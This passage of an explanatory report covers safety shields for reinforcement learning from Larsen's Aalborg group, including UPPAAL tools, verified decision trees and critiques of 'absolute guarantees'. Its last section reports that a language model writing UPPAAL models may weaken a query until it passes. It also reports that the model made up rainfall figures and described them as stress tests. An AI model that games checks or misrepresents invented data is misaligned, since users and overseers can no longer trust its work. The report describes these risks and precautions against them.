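They then trained the cars one after another under these shields and scored them by adding up the gaps over 100 seconds, so lower scores were better. The best score was 26,435, against 71,871 for cars that chose at random among the safe actions. MAPPO, a widely used method for training several agents, scored 16,854 without a shield, but the group inspected that strategy and found that the cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. In a simulated chemical plant with ten linked tanks, where lower scores were also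 better, the shielded agents scored 172 against 291 for MAPPO.

Users must write the guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". The experiments used models with finitely many states. Separate shields can also block good combinations of actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If neither agent knows what the other will do, both must always choose 0, but if one promises to choose 0, the other can safely choose 1. The paper's method checks a whole set of such promises at once, so agents can rely on each other in a circle. It searches for useful promises among a finite number of candidates.

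### UPPAAL COSHY

In 2023 the group still had to adapt the sampling to each model by hand. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, built the method into UPPAAL. The user writes a query with the safety property and the grid, and the tool does the rest:

`strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }`

This specifies a shield that keeps the ball from ever stopping, using 1,300 intervals for velocity, 550 for height and two for the ball's status (moving or stopped), which makes 1,430,000 cells. Stratego can then learn under the shield. Without the shield, the agent minimised its hits by never hitting the ball, and the ball stopped in all 10,000 test runs. The shielded agent needed about 35 hits in two minutes and no run failed, which puts the probability of failure below 0.053% at 99% confidence. That bound is much looser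 than the one obtained from the million episodes of 2023.

This automation can cause COSHY to miss rare outcomes. The 2023 method covered random effects systematically, but detecting them automatically in any UPPAAL model proved difficult, so COSHY draws them at random. The user can repeat the draw m times from each starting point. Even with m = 20, an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has only a 2% chance of appearing in the simulations from a given point. If it doesn't appear in the simulations from any other point in the cell either, COSHY computes the shield as if the outcome were impossible.

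Like the cruise-control strategy, a grid of 1.4 million cells is too large for many small devices. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so a second program, CAAP, merges them into larger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree. CAAP expands a rectangle only if all the cells in the larger rectangle allow the same actions, it doesn't overlap a finished rectangle, and it doesn't leave a remainder that would need several new rectangles. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the grid, so the compression adds no errors. CAAP reduced the ball's grid from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds, and the voltage circuit's grid from 136,800 cells to 571 regions.

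CAAP starts from the finished grid, so it saves memory but does not make the shield easier to compute. COSHY keeps the grid smaller by letting the user leave out variables that do not affect safety, such as a cost counter. Leaving out a variable that does affect safety can make the shield unsafe. COSHY also works with transformed coordinates. With energy in place of height, it computed a 1,300-cell shield for the ball in 5 seconds, and CAAP reduced it to 79 regions.

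## Larsen's public case for verified machine learning, and its limits

In spring 2021 Villum Fonden awarded Larsen 30 million Danish kroner for S4OS, a six-year project that has since helped pay for his group's work on shields. The foundation's summary, *S4OS*, promises certifiable systems that are guaranteed to meet crucial safety and security constraints.

In Aalborg University's *DKK 30 mill project grant for providing a safety shield for machine* (2021), Larsen said that machine learning is great for many systems, but that problems arise in situations the training data did not include. His example was a Tesla that fails to recognise the objects around it and smashes into the side of the road. The project would give the learner "a kind of safety shield". The article uses the phrase "absolute guarantees", but Larsen himself was more cautious ("I am not saying that things will be 100 percent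 accurate").

Larsen used the stronger phrase again the following year, in the abstract for his keynote at a symposium on dependable networked devices, held at TU Graz in Austria on 22 September 2022. He calls the trustworthy use of machine learning in safety-critical systems "a Grand Challenge". He says a domain expert or end user should be able to understand a learned component's decisions, and verification should provide absolute guarantees about the component. One example of such a guarantee is a proof that an attacker can't fool a neural network by slightly altering its input. He presents UPPAAL Stratego as a way to produce strategies that are provably safe, near-optimal and explainable, though the evidence that they are near-optimal comes mostly from simulation.

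Larsen has kept to this theme since. He gave an invited talk, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Optimal Cyber Physical Systems*, at a 2024 symposium on games and formal verification. The programme of RV 2026, a conference on runtime verification, lists him as the speaker for a new paper on shields.

Larsen also works on verified machine learning with industry. Aalborg University's *Verifiable and safe AI for Autonomous Systems* lists him as one of two contacts for a project with the pump manufacturer Grundfos, the water utilities HOFOR and Aarhus Vand, and Seluxit, his group's partner on floor heating. The project aimed to let companies synthesise safe controllers automatically. Aalborg led it from March 2021 to September 2025 as part of DIREC, the Digital Research Centre Denmark, according to the IT University of Copenhagen, which was also a partner.

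### Decision trees that a program can check

The group's main answer to the demand for understandable decisions is the decision tree. The cruise-control tree was safe because the program built it from a safe strategy. For many nonlinear systems, nobody has such a strategy. Engineers can instead train a neural network and then train a tree to imitate it, but that tree isn't guaranteed to be safe, so someone has to check it.

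Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), give a method for this. Larsen is one of the four authors. The controller reads the state at regular intervals, follows the tree to an action and keeps to that action until the next reading. The program starts with the set of all possible starting states and repeats two steps:

1. From the equations of motion, compute a set that contains every state the system can pass through before the next reading, and a smaller one for the moment of the reading itself.
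2. Send the smaller set down the tree. At a test such as x ≤ 3, a set that lies entirely on one side goes that way. If it lies on both sides, cut it in two and follow both parts. Each part ends at one action.

The computed sets may be larger than necessary, but they always contain every state the system can reach. If none of them touches a forbidden region and all of them end inside the goal, the property holds for every run, including the moments between readings. The 2015 cruise-control proof did not cover those moments.

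The number of sets can grow exponentially. A tree with three leaves can split each set into three at every reading, which would give 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets after 25 readings. In practice, most sets fall entirely on one side of most tests and are not split. Schilling and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can settle the question over unlimited time in every case, even when each action fixes how fast every variable changes.

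| System | Nodes in the tree | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 5 | the pole stays upright for ever |
| Two-link pendulum | 7 and 9 (two trees) | the free end reaches the target height |
| Car in a valley | 9 | the car reaches the top within 132 steps |
| Quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) | 177 | the drone reaches its goal without leaving a corridor |

For the quadrotor, the paper gives a running time of 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Both are short compared with an earlier verification of the neural network that the tree imitates. That verification had to split the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The new proof applies only to the tree, so an engineer who installs the original network can't rely on the proof.

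These trees vary in how easily a person can read them. The one for the pole has two tests and three leaves, and anyone can understand it at a glance. The quadrotor's has 88 tests. Any single decision uses at most ten of them, so an engineer could trace why the drone tilted at a certain moment, but could hardly predict its behaviour from the whole tree. The cruise-control tree, with 2,713 nodes, is far harder to read. Even a short list of thresholds doesn't explain why the thresholds are where they are. Schilling and colleagues rely on earlier literature for the claim that trees are readable and did not test it on people.

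A tree's size also affects how easily the program can verify it less than how easily a person can read it. In the authors' experience, verification is hard mainly when the sets often fall on both sides of a test, so a small tree may be harder to verify than a large one. They concede that their control tasks were fairly simple, and a first attempt to verify a controller that swings the pole up from a hanging position failed.

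In *In Search of Trees*, Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024) search for trees directly, noting that earlier methods may guarantee neither a tree's size nor its quality. *VESPA* (2026) verifies trees for systems that move in discrete steps. Each leaf then covers a box of states, and the program can cut boxes exactly, without the extra margin that continuous motion requires.

### What the guarantee depends on

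A more basic problem with demanding absolute guarantees is that they depend on the model, as all of UPPAAL's proofs do. In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) include among their key points that a shield can't protect against a danger the model leaves out. They are sympathetic critics, since all five work on shields and four have written papers with Larsen.

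One of their examples applies to Larsen's Tesla. A shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the camera software missed a barrier, a shield in the car would receive a state with no barrier in it and might let the car drive on. Stratego and the group's shields rely on the state they are given, so they can't by themselves prevent the failure Larsen described. They would help if the car detected the barrier but the learned controller still chose an unsafe action.

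Könighofer and colleagues also doubt that absolute safety is always a sensible goal. A delivery drone can't rule out a collision if other aircraft behave erratically enough. The practical remedy is to lower the requirement, for example by allowing a small risk. In one of their simulations, a drone had to deliver a package between buildings in gusty wind. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps let it learn faster and earn more reward than a shield that allowed none. The drone also did better with these shields than with no shield.

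Allowing some risk weakens a shield's guarantee, because the risks taken at separate steps can add up to more than the limit. Suppose an agent takes four steps, and at each one chooses between A, which is safe, and B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so the agent can choose B only once. A shield that accounts only for future risk allows B at the first step, since the agent could choose A from then on. If the agent survives, the shield allows B again at the second step for the same reason. An agent that always picks B has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield could track the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues describe such shields as conservative and hard to compute.

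### Shields from learned models

Larsen has worked on two attempts to build shields without a complete model. Of the two, *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) goes further, since its agent starts with no map of its surroundings. The user supplies only the safety property and a rule that reduces each state to what matters for safety. In the experiments, an agent crosses a grid with slippery tiles and pits, and the rule keeps the type of terrain and the directions of any adjacent pits.

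The agent first explores for 1,000 episodes without a shield. The program then learns a small MDP from the recorded runs, using an algorithm from earlier work by Larsen, Jaeger and others. It arranges the runs in a tree, merges the points from which they continue in statistically similar ways, and turns the counts into probabilities. From the MDP, the program computes a shield that looks two steps ahead and blocks an action if the chance of avoiding the pits is less than 95% of the best chance available. The agent then explores for another 1,000 episodes, and the cycle repeats 30 times. During training, the program treats an action it has never seen in a given situation as harmless, because otherwise the agent could never try it there. For the final shield, the authors propose treating such actions as unsafe.

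They tested this on 24 grids of three shapes. In the largest grid with walls, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents failed to do so after 30,000. The shield made no difference in the smallest grids, or in grids of any size for one of the three shapes, where the pits lay further from the best routes. Shielding helped most when the learned model was much smaller than the grid.

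None of this protects the agent at the start of training. In the larger grids where it had to pass close to pits, both kinds of agent consistently fell in during the first episodes. The paper states that "we cannot enforce absolute safety", because the agent has to experience some accidents to learn what causes them. Such accidents are acceptable in a simulator, but not when a real car is learning to avoid barriers.

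*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on the RV 2026 programme, assumes more. The user must supply the model's graph, meaning all the states and which of them can follow each action, but not the transition probabilities. Larsen, Brorholt and their co-authors consider this much more realistic than assuming exact probabilities. The probabilities matter only when absolute safety is impossible or too restrictive.

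For each probability, the program keeps a lower and an upper bound, which move closer together as data comes in. Suppose the bounds on an action's risk are 10% and 30%, and the user accepts a risk of up to 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower bound and allows it. The paper's standard shield is robust. It allows actions with a risk of up to 5% over the next 100 steps, and the program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

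A robust shield can block safe actions because there is too little data about them, and the agent then never gathers the data that would show they are safe. In the experiments, the agent therefore ignored the shield in 5% of its training steps, or about five steps in a run of 100, and picked at random from all actions. Without this, it missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Even with the random steps, the agent had about as many accidents during training in most environments as one whose shield used the true probabilities.

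The finished strategies were mostly much safer than unshielded ones, but they earned less reward. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a source of gravity, the unshielded strategy earned 30.35 and crashed in 99.2% of runs. With the adaptive shield, the strategy earned 8.27 and crashed in 3.9%. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5%. Much of the lost reward was therefore due to not knowing those probabilities.

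The 5% limit did not always hold for whole runs. In an aircraft task with another plane that changes altitude at random, 8.3% of runs were unsafe. The shield mostly fell back on the safest available actions because it needed more data to learn the other plane's behaviour. It also tended to keep the agent on a familiar route when an unexplored one might have been safer.

A shield that looks too few steps ahead can provide no protection. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip, then follows its chosen road for 100 steps. With a shield that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of runs were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead, no runs were unsafe. All five environments were simulations with at most 2,000 states.

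### Language models that help to write UPPAAL models

Someone still has to write a model, or at least its graph, and many engineers lack the expertise to do so. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and two Aalborg colleagues (2026) try to reduce the expertise needed by connecting UPPAAL to Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which can then edit models, write queries and read the results. The user states what they want, Claude proposes a model or a change, and UPPAAL checks it.

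One of the seven test cases was a conveyor-belt sorter like the early LEGO machine. The model had only one timer for the piston, so a second black box would reset the timer before the piston had pushed the first box off. Claude gave each black box its own timer and reformulated the model so that UPPAAL could handle more boxes. The session took 17 minutes and four user requests, and the authors say they had never developed this model so far themselves. In another case, Claude found two bugs in a lane-changing model that the authors had repeatedly failed to fix.

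UPPAAL also revealed a mistake by Claude. In a model of a network that sends messages in fixed time slots, Claude predicted that clock errors would cause a missed deadline with probability 1/64. Statistical model checking estimated the probability at between 0.027 and 0.038, about twice as high. An exhaustive search then showed that Claude had overlooked a second combination of clock errors, so the probability is 2/64, or 0.031.

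Such checks work only if the model and the queries are right, and here the language model writes both. Dolog and colleagues warn that it may choose the wrong abstraction, state a property that holds trivially, or weaken a query until it passes. The hard part then becomes judging whether the model is valid, rather than checking it. One precaution is to trust a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the model. In the sorter case, UPPAAL reported violations when there were too few timers.

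In a storm-water pond model that Claude built from scratch, the comparison between two controllers depended heavily on which property was checked. A learned controller and one that set the outlet at random each let the pond overflow in roughly 5% of simulated days, so a check of overflow alone would have rated them equally. But the random controller rarely caused overflow only because it kept the pond nearly empty, at an average level of 0.22 metres, compared with 1.32 metres under the learned controller. The learned controller was hardly satisfactory either, since it let the level fall below the required minimum in 58% of runs.

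The authors rate the models highly and call the gain in productivity substantial. These are their own judgements, based on a single session per case, and they plan to repeat the sessions and involve more users. They leave it to experts in each field to judge whether a model fits the real system. For the pond, Claude made up the rainfall and told the user that the figures were stress tests. They ranged from 34 to 108 mm a day, while Denmark averages about 2 mm, and UPPAAL can't detect a mistake of that kind.
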